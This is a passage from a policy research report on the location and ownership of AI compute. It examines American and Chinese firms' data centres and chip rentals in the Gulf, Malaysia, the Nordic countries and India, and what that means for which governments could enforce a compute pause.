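| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The paper adds the American and Chinese rows and concludes that foreign companies operate about 53 percent of the investment. But only 1 of the 5 percentage points for Chinese companies is for investment outside China, where they are foreign, so the correct sum is about 49 percent.

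American operators were also more widespread than Chinese ones. Among the countries where the researchers could link investment to American or Chinese operators, 26 had only American ones and eight, mainly in Africa and South Asia, had only Chinese ones. Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa each had more than $10 billion in projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

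To get a worldwide figure, Richardson and colleagues used an estimate by the market-research firm Synergy Research Group that 54 percent of compute capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, the total within American jurisdiction is 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76, or 76 percent. Using the 56 percent figure for AI projects instead gives 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.56 = 0.80, or 80 percent.

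The two results include every data centre in the United States, even if a foreign company runs it, and American-operated ones elsewhere. They therefore estimate how much compute the United States could claim jurisdiction over on the basis of territory, nationality or both. The share that American companies operate could be smaller.

### How well the 76 percent holds up

The projects without a known operator make the largest difference to the total. It is 76 percent if American companies run none of them and 93 percent if they run all of them. American companies account for about 75 percent of the investment in projects whose operator is known. If their share of the rest is the same, the total is 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.75, or a little over 88 percent.

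Some of these operators are unknown because the data include planned projects, and companies may announce a site before they choose who will run it. Plans are also a poor measure of compute. The researchers found reports of setbacks, such as delays and cancellations, for 12 percent of all projects and 30 percent of those in Malaysia. If a project never opens, a government has no machines to stop, however large the announced budget was.

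The researchers warn, however, that 76 percent may be too high, because they had little public information about Chinese investment and data centres in China are less likely to have American operators. In the table, Chinese operators have 0 percent of the AI investment, although China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

Investment is a rough substitute for compute even where the data are good. A billion dollars that a government spent on ordinary servers for its records in 2021 counts the same as a billion that a cloud company spent mostly on accelerators in 2024. Many projects also have no published value, which probably explains why operators from third countries have 12 percent of the projects but almost none of the investment. American cloud companies publicize their spending, so weighting by investment may overstate their share.

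The researchers also define an operator broadly, as any company that runs a data centre or provides cloud services. Their list of American operators includes both Amazon and Equinix. Equinix mainly rents space to customers who install their own servers, so it could cut the power to a customer's machines but couldn't log in and stop a particular job.

The 54 percent is doubtful for AI because Synergy's estimate covers hyperscale data centres of all kinds. According to Epoch AI's customs count, 72 percent of AI compute is in the United States. Combining that with the 56 percent for AI projects gives 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.56, or 88 percent. But this assumes that American companies operate more than half of the compute in China, which is implausible. If they operate none of it, and 56 percent of the compute in the remaining countries, the result is 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56, or 82 percent. The published 80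 percent is close to this partly because it understates the share of compute in the United States and overstates the share that American companies operate in China, and these errors offset each other.

American companies also supply, fund and own foreign sites, as well as operating them. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies had roles like these in 68 percent of all investment and 93 percent of AI investment. Every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used American designs. Washington's item-based controls could therefore apply to many projects where it has no claim over the operator.

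### Host country against owner's nationality

Neither the count by location nor the count by ownership shows how much compute American companies own in other countries. Measuring that requires recording both the host country and the owner's home country for each cluster. No one has published a worldwide table of compute by host country and owner's home country, but the totals for each country limit what some of its cells can contain.

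The two counts can be compared at the end of 2025. Applying Banyan Hill's yearly shares to the growth in chip deliveries puts about 68 percent of the compute delivered by then in the United States. American companies owned at least 79 percent. Even if they owned every chip in the United States, they must also have owned at least about 11 percent of the world's compute in other countries.

If about 10 percent of the world's compute was in China, about 22 percent was in countries other than China and the United States. Epoch AI knows of no American hyperscaler that has put restricted-market Nvidia chips in a data centre in China, so it is reasonable to treat American ownership there as zero. American companies could then have had at most 22 percent of the world's compute abroad, and must have had at least 57 percent at home.

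The table gives percentages of world AI compute at the end of 2025:

| Host country | American owner | Chinese owner | Other or unidentified owner | All owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57 to 68 | Unknown | Unknown | About 68 |
| China | About 0 (assumed) | Most of the Chinese total | Unknown | About 10 |
| All other countries | 11 to 22 | Unknown | Unknown | About 22 |
| World | At least 79 | Just over 5, or nearly 9 with smuggled chips | At most 12 or 13, after smuggled chips | 100 |

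The 11 percent minimum is uncertain because it is the difference between two large estimates that come from different methods. An error of three points in either estimate would change the minimum by three points. If the United States already had 72 percent at the end of 2025, the minimum would fall to 7 percent.

The operator study gives a partial check. If American companies owned 56 percent of the compute outside the United States and China, matching their share of AI investment, those holdings would be about 12 percent of the world total, which is within the range but near the bottom. The comparison treats operators as owners, which is usually but not always right for hyperscalers. Microsoft, for instance, rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them to its own customers.

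Separate rows for Malaysia, India, Norway or the United Arab Emirates would be almost entirely unknowns. Customs records don't identify the owners, Epoch AI's ownership data exclude location, and lists of individual clusters are too incomplete to make up for this. For these countries, the evidence has to come from particular companies and sites.

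## Examine US firms' clusters in the Gulf, Malaysia, the Nordics and India

An American company whose name is on a foreign data centre may own the chips, rent them from a local firm, or only have sold them. The US government can order an owner to shut its chips down, but it can only order a renter to stop using them. Many of the best-known projects have no chips installed yet, so a pause would not currently stop any computing there.

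Analysts usually measure a site by its IT power, the electricity available to the computers. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent, according to Epoch AI, so a campus that can draw 1,000 megawatts (MW) from the grid may have only 670 to 830 MW for computing. Developers don't always specify whether they mean IT power or total power.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Data Centers* (2026) gives about 13.9 million H100e for the sites it tracked on 4 September. Later that month, Epoch AI estimated that its tracked sites held 44 percent of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of roughly 32 million H100e. A site with 320,000 H100e would therefore hold about 1 percent of the world's AI compute. The true total may be somewhat higher or lower, because Epoch AI may have added sites between the two dates.

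### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE, near Abu Dhabi, is the largest American-linked project in the Gulf. People often confuse it with the UAE-US AI Campus, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) explains. The campus is planned to hold up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres, and Stargate UAE is its 1 GW first phase.

The site's developer has close ties to the UAE government. Khazna Data Centers, a subsidiary of the AI firm G42, is developing the site, according to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. When the partners announced the project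 in May 2025, they named OpenAI and Oracle as its operators.

The United States could therefore order OpenAI and Oracle to stop work, but G42 would still have the building and probably the chips. G42 could hire another operator, and the UAE would be unlikely to intervene unless it had joined the pause.

There is no firm evidence that any of the chips are running. On 23 November 2026 Epoch AI still listed current capacity as zero. It projected that two buildings with 200 MW, or 253,000 H100e, would open in December, but its newest satellite image was a year old. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that the first 200 MW are nearly finished, but in late October The National described progress as unclear.

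Epoch AI expects the other 800 MW to be complete in January 2028, bringing the site to a full gigawatt and about 2 million H100e, although its latest image showed no clear sign of work beyond the first two buildings. Two million H100e would have been about 6 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, but the share would be much smaller by 2028 because the total is growing quickly.

American export licences could limit the project as much as construction does. Epoch AI cites reports that agreements let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 leading Nvidia chips a year. Filling the first 200 MW with Nvidia's B300, which has roughly 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100, would use about a year's allowance. The full gigawatt would need about 800,000 B300s, or eight years' allowance. Newer chips would shorten that time considerably, so the schedule depends on which models Washington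 approves as well as how many.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 B300-generation chips if it met security and reporting requirements. That is about 88,000 H100e, roughly a third of what the first 200 MW would hold. According to Reuters, the UAE had also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States to get access to the chips.

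These terms restrict the Emirati side's choice of partners and commit some of its money. As reported, they don't oblige the UAE to switch anything off. In a pause, Washington's leverage over G42 would come mainly from chips that G42 hadn't yet received.

Emirati officials also want a say in who can access the machines from abroad. In November, the government's head of cybersecurity, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, called for securing data centres as "sovereign assets" and extending protection to "every vendor with remote access", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). He was talking about security, not a pause, but an American operator would need remote access to carry out an order from Washington without help on site. A host government that supervises this access could also block it.

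### Microsoft in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia

Microsoft's compute in the UAE is smaller than Stargate's planned capacity, but it already exists and is American-owned. In November 2025, Microsoft disclosed that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, under licences from the Biden administration. The Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 in September. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's rated capacity, so the two amounts total about 26,000 H100e, less than 0.1% of the world total.

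Microsoft needed export licences even for its own data centres, because the UAE is on the 2023 US list of controlled destinations. In 2024 it also signed a binding assurance agreement with G42, which the companies developed with the US and UAE governments. The US government can therefore control the machines in these data centres both through the owner's nationality and through the licence conditions.

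In November 2025, Microsoft and G42 announced another 200 MW of data-centre capacity, which Khazna was to supply by the end of 2026. If Microsoft installs its own chips there, the chips will be American-owned and the building Emirati. Filling 200 MW with B300s would take nearly ten times the compute covered by the licences Microsoft had disclosed, so the building's size is a poor guide to how much compute Microsoft is allowed to run there.

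Investment figures are even less informative. Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026) puts Microsoft's spending in the UAE at $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029, but that pays for much more than accelerators. Electricity use gives a better upper limit on AI compute. The National reports that all the country's data centres used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of roughly 340 MW. That includes cooling and ordinary servers, so the AI compute running in the UAE that year must have been well below what Stargate's first gigawatt would add.

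Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. Its American partners have different roles:

- Nvidia agreed to supply chips for up to 500 MW of data centres over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300s. AMD made a similar agreement. These are sales, and they leave the chips in Saudi hands.
- Amazon's cloud division and Humain announced a joint "AI Zone" in the kingdom. Any accelerators that Amazon owns there would count as American.
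- xAI and Humain announced a 500 MW data centre in November 2025. If Humain owns the chips, xAI will be a tenant.

Humain received the same authorisation as G42, for up to 35,000 chips, on similar conditions. At the density that Epoch AI assumes for Stargate UAE, these chips would use about 70 MW, a seventh of the capacity announced for the xAI project alone. Chips for the remaining capacity depended on further licences, so the announced megawatts are a poor guide to how much compute Saudi Arabia could switch off.

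### The war with Iran

The war began in February 2026, and Iran responded to American and Israeli airstrikes by firing on Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that presented Stargate UAE as a potential target. In October a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards warned that AI facilities across the region could be attacked next if fighting resumed.

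Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans in response. Four of them expected the 5 GW campus to become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first phase would go ahead near Al Dhafra Air Base, with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned but acknowledged that it continually reviewed the project's details.

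Dispersal would make a pause harder to verify. Satellites can watch one large desert campus fairly easily, and a small team could inspect it. A dozen hardened sites, some of them underground, would need far more inspectors, and much less would be visible from above. The National also notes that large training runs work best when the chips are close together. Splitting the campus could therefore make it less useful for those runs, which are the main target of a pause.

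The attacks may also make host governments less willing to treat a foreign company's cluster as a purely commercial matter. The damaged sites belonged to Amazon, but the UAE and Bahrain had to defend them.

### American companies in Johor

Johor's compute differs from the Gulf's in that much of it is already running and outsiders often can't tell who owns it. Fortune (2025) explains that the industry came because training a language model, unlike running services such as games and share trading, doesn't require data centres close to users. For the same reason, a company could move training from a country that joined a pause to one that didn't.

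DayOne Nusajaya is the largest Johor site in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates its capacity at 473 MW and 584,000 H100e, or nearly 2 percent of the world total in September. About half of that capacity, 240 MW with 282,000 H100e, appeared to be operating by January 2026. The rest is less certain, because Epoch AI added the remaining four buildings in October, assuming they would need six months after April to finish construction and reach full capacity.

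Electrical capacity understates how much of the site's compute is new. The first 50 MW opened by the end of 2024 and hold about 34,000 H100e, or 680 per megawatt. The four newest buildings hold about 1,300 per megawatt, if the estimate is right. An order that closed half the site's electrical capacity could therefore stop much more or much less than half its compute, depending on which buildings it closed.

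DayOne, which owns the Nusajaya site in Malaysia, has its headquarters in Singapore, according to TechNode Global. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips there as unknown. The owner could be Oracle, which uses DayOne's data centres to serve ByteDance, according to BeBeez. If Oracle owns some of the chips, the United States can give it orders about them. If the chips belong to a Chinese customer of DayOne, the United States has only its item-based controls.

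The staff on site are largely subject to Malaysian authority. TechNode Global reports that DayOne is setting up a centre in Johor to train more than 1,000 operations engineers over time. Such engineers keep the power and cooling running, and they could stop a cluster even if someone abroad held the administrative passwords.

Other large companies that lease out data centre space also make the American share harder to determine. BeBeez reports that at the end of 2024, Bridge Data Centres operated 32 percent of Malaysia's built IT capacity, DayOne 29 percent and the Australian company AirTrunk 13 percent. Bridge was a subsidiary of ChinData, which was backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital. One could call Bridge American because of its shareholders, but its tenants may own all the accelerators in its data centres.

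American cloud companies also invest in their own sites. *Malaysia's Data Center Boom* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that Microsoft was spending billions of dollars in Johor. An American order would apply most simply to chips that Microsoft itself owns there, and the November export rule usually exempts those chips from needing a licence. The number of chips Microsoft has installed in Johor is not public.

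### Malaysia's permit for chips that leave

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips needs a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The requirement also covers chips that only pass through Malaysia, whether or not they change ships there. The ministry also cited the Act's rule that traders who know or reasonably suspect that an item not on the control list is meant for misuse must notify the authorities at least 30 days before it moves.

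The rule took effect immediately. It complements US licensing, which determines which buyers may bring chips into Malaysia, by letting Malaysia decide whether the chips may leave. Neither the permit nor the notice applies to chips that stay in their racks, so the Malaysian government would need another law to stop a training run.

The permit could matter during a pause. Suppose the Singaporean owner of the hypothetical Malaysian cluster tried to ship its 10,000 H100e to a country outside the agreement. Malaysia could refuse the permit and keep the chips where its officials could watch them. It could also refuse if the owner were trying to retrieve the chips on Singapore's orders. In either case, control over exports strengthens the host government, because an owner that can't remove its chips has to negotiate with the country where they are installed.

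Enforcement is the weak point of the permit requirement. Smugglers can ship servers without applying for a permit, and the gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records suggests that some servers may have left Malaysia undeclared. The requirement still makes such shipments an offence under Malaysian law, as well as a possible breach of American rules.

### Sweden, Finland and Denmark

The Nordic countries offer data centres cold air and cheap low-carbon electricity, but their legal positions differ. Sweden, Finland and Denmark belong to the European Union, so an EU regulation binds them directly. Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to it. A new single-market law applies in Norway only after a joint committee has added it to the EEA agreement. Norway takes no part in the EU's common trade policy.

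If the EU joined a compute pause, Norway would still have to decide for itself. The three Nordic EU members might also insist on deciding for themselves, because the EU treaties leave national security to each state.

Microsoft, Google and Meta own large sites in the Nordic countries. Microsoft opened its Swedish cloud region in 2021 and later promised $3.2 billion to expand its cloud and AI infrastructure there, according to the investment firm EQT. Google pledged another €1 billion for its Finnish campus. Meta has run data centres in Luleå, Sweden, since 2013 and in Odense, Denmark, since 2019. But the companies built these sites over years for search, cloud storage and social networks, and they don't publish how many accelerators each one holds.

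Planned capacity is a particularly bad guide in Finland. Converge Digest reports that the grid operator, Fingrid, is processing connection requests for about 24 GW, mostly from data centres. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks worldwide have 15.7 GW of IT power in total, so most of the Finnish requests can't represent data centres that will open soon.

### CoreWeave and Narvik in Norway

Norway has one modest American-owned cluster whose status is clear. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* (2026) describes a 42 MW site in Agder, southern Norway, with about 51,000 H100e. CoreWeave owns the chips and apparently rents the whole building from Bulk Infrastructure, a Norwegian firm. Norway can order the power cut, and the United States can order CoreWeave to shut the machines down. OpenAI may be the user, but Epoch AI considers that speculative.

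The better-known project is in Narvik, north of the Arctic Circle, and the American firms' roles in it have changed since 2025. EnergyTech's *230-MW Stargate Norway AI Project Unites OpenAI, NVIDIA and Hydropower* described it as OpenAI's first European data centre, in partnership with the British company Nscale and the Norwegian investment group Aker. Microsoft then signed a five-year agreement worth about $6.2 billion, according to Blackridge Research's *Top Upcoming Data Centers in Norway (2026 Pipeline)*. *Inside the AI Boom's Arctic Outpost* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by June Nscale was building the complex for Microsoft and its customer OpenAI.

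Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) lists Nscale as the likely owner of the chips and Microsoft as the likely user. The chips would therefore probably be British-owned, even though two American names are attached to the project. The Norwegian company Aker also holds about 23 percent of Nscale, according to Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026). Nscale has formed a joint venture with the regional energy group Nordkraft to manage the facilities, as Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* reports.

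If Washington ordered Microsoft and OpenAI to stop work in Narvik, Nscale could look for other customers, but that would be expensive. Microsoft and Anthropic account for around 85 percent of Nscale's contracts, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft scraps UK data centre deal with Nscale, Telegraph says*. An American order to those two tenants would therefore put severe financial pressure on Nscale, which the United States could not command directly.

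Tenancies can also end for ordinary reasons. Microsoft withdrew from a lease at Nscale's planned site in Essex, England, after it emerged that the grid would probably not supply power until after 2030. Tech.eu reports that Aker's chief executive called the contract relatively minor. In a count of compute by user, however, Microsoft's departure changed the site's nationality, even though no chips had been installed or moved.

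Narvik had no running compute when Epoch AI last examined it, in August. A satellite image from July showed cooling equipment but no operational building. Epoch AI projected 92 MW and 265,000 H100e by the end of 2026, but *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that the contractor Hent will finish three buildings with a total of 100 MW in 2027. If those are the buildings that Epoch AI counted, part of the compute will arrive later than projected. Microsoft has also ordered more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips for Narvik in 2027, according to Converge Digest.

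Reports that 6.4 of 30 MW were running at Nscale's "flagship" Norwegian site refer to Glomfjord, a separate site, according to ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода*. A transformer fire, cooling leaks and restrictions by local authorities contributed to delays there. Nscale's prospectus listed five operating data centres totalling only 55 MW, against contracts worth about $103 billion.

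The US government has not attached special licence terms like those for the UAE to chips for the Nordic countries, but its general restriction on renting to Chinese customers applies.

### Google, Microsoft and Amazon in India

Most of the compute that American companies have promised India does not exist yet. Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update* counts 322 MW of data centres under construction and more than 8 GW of committed and planned capacity. Even the 322 MW includes all kinds of data centres, not just those for AI.

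Google's plan is the largest from an American company for a single site. Google intends to build a gigawatt-scale AI campus with AdaniConneX in the port city of Visakhapatnam for about $15 billion over five years, according to Business Today (2026). AdaniConneX is a joint venture between the Indian conglomerate Adani and the American company EdgeConneX. The chips will presumably be Google's, since Google uses its own TPUs, but its partner may own some of the buildings and power equipment. An American order would then stop the computing, but the Indian partner would still have a site it could offer to someone else.

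Microsoft and Amazon already run cloud regions in India and have promised to expand. Baxi lists $17.5 billion from Microsoft for 2026 to 2029 and $35 billion from Amazon by 2030. Amazon's figure covers all its Indian businesses, including online shopping, and Baxi ties only $15.3 billion of it to cloud investment in Hyderabad and the Mumbai region.

The Indian government has mainly offered incentives. DW reports that it gave data centres infrastructure status, which makes financing easier to get, and that some states relaxed their land-use rules. The national budget of February 2026 added a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. These companies must sell to customers in India through an Indian reseller. This arrangement encourages a foreign company to run its cloud from a building that an Indian company owns. India and the foreign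 company's home government would then each have a claim over a different firm.

American chip licences are a smaller obstacle in India than in the Gulf or Malaysia. India is neither on the 2023 destination list nor among the five countries in the November 2026 rule. An Indian company can therefore usually buy accelerators without the kind of licence G42 needs, and Washington has fewer conditions to enforce later.

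### Reliance as landlord and as owner

In June 2026, Reliance Industries, the Indian energy and telecommunications group, agreed to build a 168 MW data centre for Meta in the western city of Jamnagar. *Meta and Reliance Industries Strike Deal for 168 MW AI Data Center* (Ashish, 2026) reports that Meta will lease the capacity and pay the full cost of energy and water.

The building will be Indian-owned, but whether the chips are too depends on the lease. A large technology company that rents a building usually brings its own servers. If Meta does so, the chips will be American-owned and Meta can switch them off. If Reliance supplies the chips as well, Meta will only be renting them, and Reliance could rent them to another company during a pause. Neither satellite images nor the headline figure of 168 MW would show who owns the chips.

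Reliance has also proposed its own 1 GW campus. Baxtel's *Reliance* lists it as planned, with the land secured and no operating facility. The companies announced the American contribution, an agreement to supply Nvidia chips, in October 2024. If Reliance buys and operates the chips, they will be Indian-owned and on Indian territory. The United States could withhold later deliveries, but it would have no American owner or operator to give orders to.

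Reliance is expanding beyond Jamnagar. *After Google And Adani, Reliance Puts Vizag On World’s AI Data Centre* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the company has joined Google and Adani in investing in Visakhapatnam. The city may therefore have American-owned and Indian-owned chips in neighbouring buildings.

### Where location and ownership diverge

The best-known projects account for little of the compute that American companies own abroad. The earlier comparison of the two world counts implied that these companies held at least 11 percent of the world total abroad at the end of 2025, or about 2.2 million H100e. CoreWeave's site in Norway and Microsoft's licensed chips in the UAE come to about 77,000 H100e. Adding DayOne Nusajaya would bring that to only about 660,000, even if American companies owned every chip there. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary cloud regions, whose owners are known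 but whose capacity is not public.

Those sites currently matter more for a pause than Stargate UAE does. American nationality is also most useful as a basis for jurisdiction there, because the same company usually owns and runs the chips. In the table, a chip owner's home country is the country where its ultimate headquarters is located.

| Cluster or group of sites | Running in late 2026 | Host country | Chip owner's home country | Different governments? | American link |
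|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | None confirmed | UAE | UAE (likely) | No | Operators and user |
| Microsoft's UAE data centres | Up to about 26,000 H100e under the disclosed licences | UAE | United States | Yes | Owner |
| Humain's own chips | Not confirmed | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia | No | Chip sale; tenancy if xAI rents them |
| DayOne Nusajaya | 240 to 473 MW | Malaysia | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly Oracle |
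| Microsoft's own sites in Johor | Not public | Malaysia | United States | Yes | Owner |
| Microsoft, Google and Meta sites in the EU's Nordic members | Not public | Sweden, Finland, Denmark | United States | Yes | Owner |
| CoreWeave Norway | 42 MW | Norway | United States | Yes | Owner of the chips, tenant of the building |
| Narvik | None confirmed | Norway | United Kingdom (likely) | Yes, but neither is the United States | Tenancy |
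| Microsoft and Amazon cloud regions in India | Not public | India | United States | Yes | Owner |
| Google in Visakhapatnam | Planned, about 1 GW | India | United States (expected) | Yes | Owner of the chips |
| Meta in Jamnagar | Planned, 168 MW | India | United States if Meta brings the chips | Depends on the lease | Tenancy of the building, at least |
| Reliance's own campus in Jamnagar | Planned, 1 GW | India | India | No | Chip sale |

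## Examine the capacity Chinese firms use outside China

American companies usually own the accelerators they run abroad, but in the best-documented Chinese cases, the company rents them from a foreign provider. Beijing can therefore order ByteDance to stop using a cluster in Malaysia, but it can't order the cluster's owner to switch it off.

Chinese companies rent abroad largely because of American export controls. TechSpot summarises a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in foreign-owned data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. This shift had accelerated since April 2025, when the United States tightened its controls. Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips through the cloud without a quantity limit, King (2026) notes in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, whereas licences for the less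 powerful H200 reportedly allowed each Chinese customer at most 75,000 chips.

### Owning, operating and renting

A Chinese company can own a foreign data centre and its chips, operate chips that somebody else owns, or rent computing time from a foreign provider. Each arrangement gives Beijing a different amount of control.

| Arrangement | What Beijing can do | What the host government can do | What Washington can do |
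|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company owns and runs the chips | Order the parent to have its foreign subsidiary shut them down | Order the subsidiary to stop, or enter the site | Withhold new American chips and enforce any licence conditions |
| Chinese company operates a foreign owner's chips | Order the operator to shut them down, though the owner may find a new operator | Order the owner or operator to stop, or enter the site | Give orders to the owner if it is American; otherwise rely on licences |
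| Chinese company rents computing time | Order the user to stop sending work | Order the provider to stop, or enter the site | Give orders to the provider if it is American; otherwise restrict which customers it may serve |

The largest Chinese-owned project on record is in Thailand. The Thai government approved a plan by TikTok, ByteDance's video service, to add servers there for 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion), according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). If ByteDance's subsidiary owns the servers, Beijing can exercise authority over them through the parent company, as can Thailand because they are on its territory. The budget is a poor guide to the project's AI compute because a video service also needs a lot of ordinary storage and networking.

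Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have also opened cloud zones for AI in Thailand. The services carry their names, which suggests that they operate the machines. They may own the chips or lease them. If they lease them, a Thai or other foreign owner could take the machines back.

### ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia

In 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance and Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, planned to install about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems in Malaysia. This is the largest documented rental with a public chip count. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* puts the total at about 36,000 B200 chips and notes that ByteDance could not have bought these chips for use in China, even after the Trump administration relaxed its rules.

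If a B200, like the newer B300, counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, the cluster would have about 90,000 H100e, or about 0.3 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026.

Aolani would formally own and operate the cluster, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia chips, would supply the hardware. Nvidia had no objection to ByteDance using the cluster, as long as the cluster's builders complied with American export controls.

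Most of the chips had not arrived when the plan became public. The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* puts the cost of the planned hardware at more than $2.5 billion, but an Aolani spokesman told the *Journal* that the company was operating with about $100 million of hardware. At the plan's average price of about $69,000 per chip, $100 million would buy about 1,400 B200s.

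The November export rule makes the rest harder to deliver because Aolani now needs an American licence to receive chips in Malaysia. WilmerHale notes that shipments on their way when BIS published the rule had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures would show how many chips Aolani has, but not necessarily how many ByteDance uses.

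### Tencent's Japanese provider and ByteDance in Norway

In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100e, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Japan is the provider's home country, but it is the host country only for the chips installed there, and the provider can install chips elsewhere.

Tencent's contract works out at $80,000 per chip, more than Aolani's planned hardware would cost to buy. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because the rent presumably also covers electricity, the building and staff. Still, a customer that pays this much is renting the machines for a large part of their useful life. The Carnegie Endowment describes the same pattern in Southeast Asia, where Chinese customers have reserved much of the upcoming capacity for five to seven years. A provider that shut down reserved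 machines during a pause might have to compensate its customer, unless the host government's order excused it from the contract.

ByteDance gets its Norwegian compute from Nscale, the British company building the Narvik complex. Nscale signed the contract with Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). The chips amount to about 5,000 H100e, a small cluster by current standards, but Spring accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

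Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in its filings for an American stock-market listing. A supporting document merely listed Spring as a significant customer. The compute is in Norway and its owner is British, while Spring, the user, is incorporated in Singapore and has a Chinese ultimate parent. Counting users by the name on the contract would therefore have assigned this compute to Singapore.

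### How much Chinese companies rent

The Malaysian, Japanese and Norwegian deals cover about 53,000 B200s, or roughly 130,000 H100e. Chinese companies certainly rent more than this in total. For example, Oracle serves ByteDance from DayOne's data centres, but the number of chips is not public.

King estimated a ceiling by working down from the number of chips sold:

1. Chip companies sold about 20 million H100e worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025.
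2. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million.
3. Subtracting the compute that the leading American AI developers use at cloud providers leaves about 11 million.
4. Sorting through the remaining buyers, whom Epoch AI groups as "Other", reduces the total to about 9 million.

Chinese companies would have had to rent every available chip to reach 9 million H100e, so the true figure must be far lower. King added up the rentals that journalists had reported to get a lower bound of about 670,000 H100e. She thinks the real number is probably close to that if the reports are accurate. Analysts at ChinaTalk got about 1 million from a simulation that repeats the calculation with many different plausible inputs.

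Even the lower bound is uncertain. A news report may describe chips that nobody has installed yet, as with most of Aolani's cluster, and some rentals never become public. King knows of no provider that shares its figures with the public or the US government. ChinaTalk argues that the government cannot know how Chinese companies use foreign compute unless providers have to check who their customers are.

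The November rule should produce some of that information. National Law Review explains that BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers, including who owns or controls them. Licence applications from existing providers could also give BIS its first systematic list of big rentals, although a provider that drops its Chinese customers won't appear on it.

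Estimates of how much these rentals add to China's compute depend on whether the starting total includes smuggled chips. King reports that ChinaTalk's figure of 1 million H100e would increase China's compute by at least 80 percent. That implies a starting total of at most 1.25 million H100e, close to what China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025. Including Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would raise the starting total to about 1.9 million and reduce the increase to a little over 50 percent.

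In contrast, Richardson and colleagues' operator study attributes only about 1 percent of the investment to Chinese companies outside China. Its data end in the third quarter of 2024, more than a year before Tencent's deal. Newer data would still leave out Chinese firms' use of clusters run by other companies, because the study classifies projects by operator. It would list the Malaysian cluster under Aolani and the Norwegian one under Nscale, and ByteDance would not appear at all.

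At the end of 2025, countries other than the United States and China had about 22 percent of the world's AI compute, or roughly 4.4 million H100e. If Chinese companies rented 670,000 H100e there, they used about 15 percent of those countries' compute. The share would be lower if some of the rented chips were in the United States or had not yet been installed.

### What Beijing could order

ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing, Alibaba in Hangzhou and Tencent in Shenzhen, but each group's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Under the incorporation test that the International Court of Justice preferred in *Barcelona Traction*, none of the three parents is Chinese. This hardly weakens the Chinese government's authority over the groups in practice. It can use its territorial jurisdiction because their senior managers and much of their business are in China, and the subsidiaries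 that run their services there are Chinese companies.

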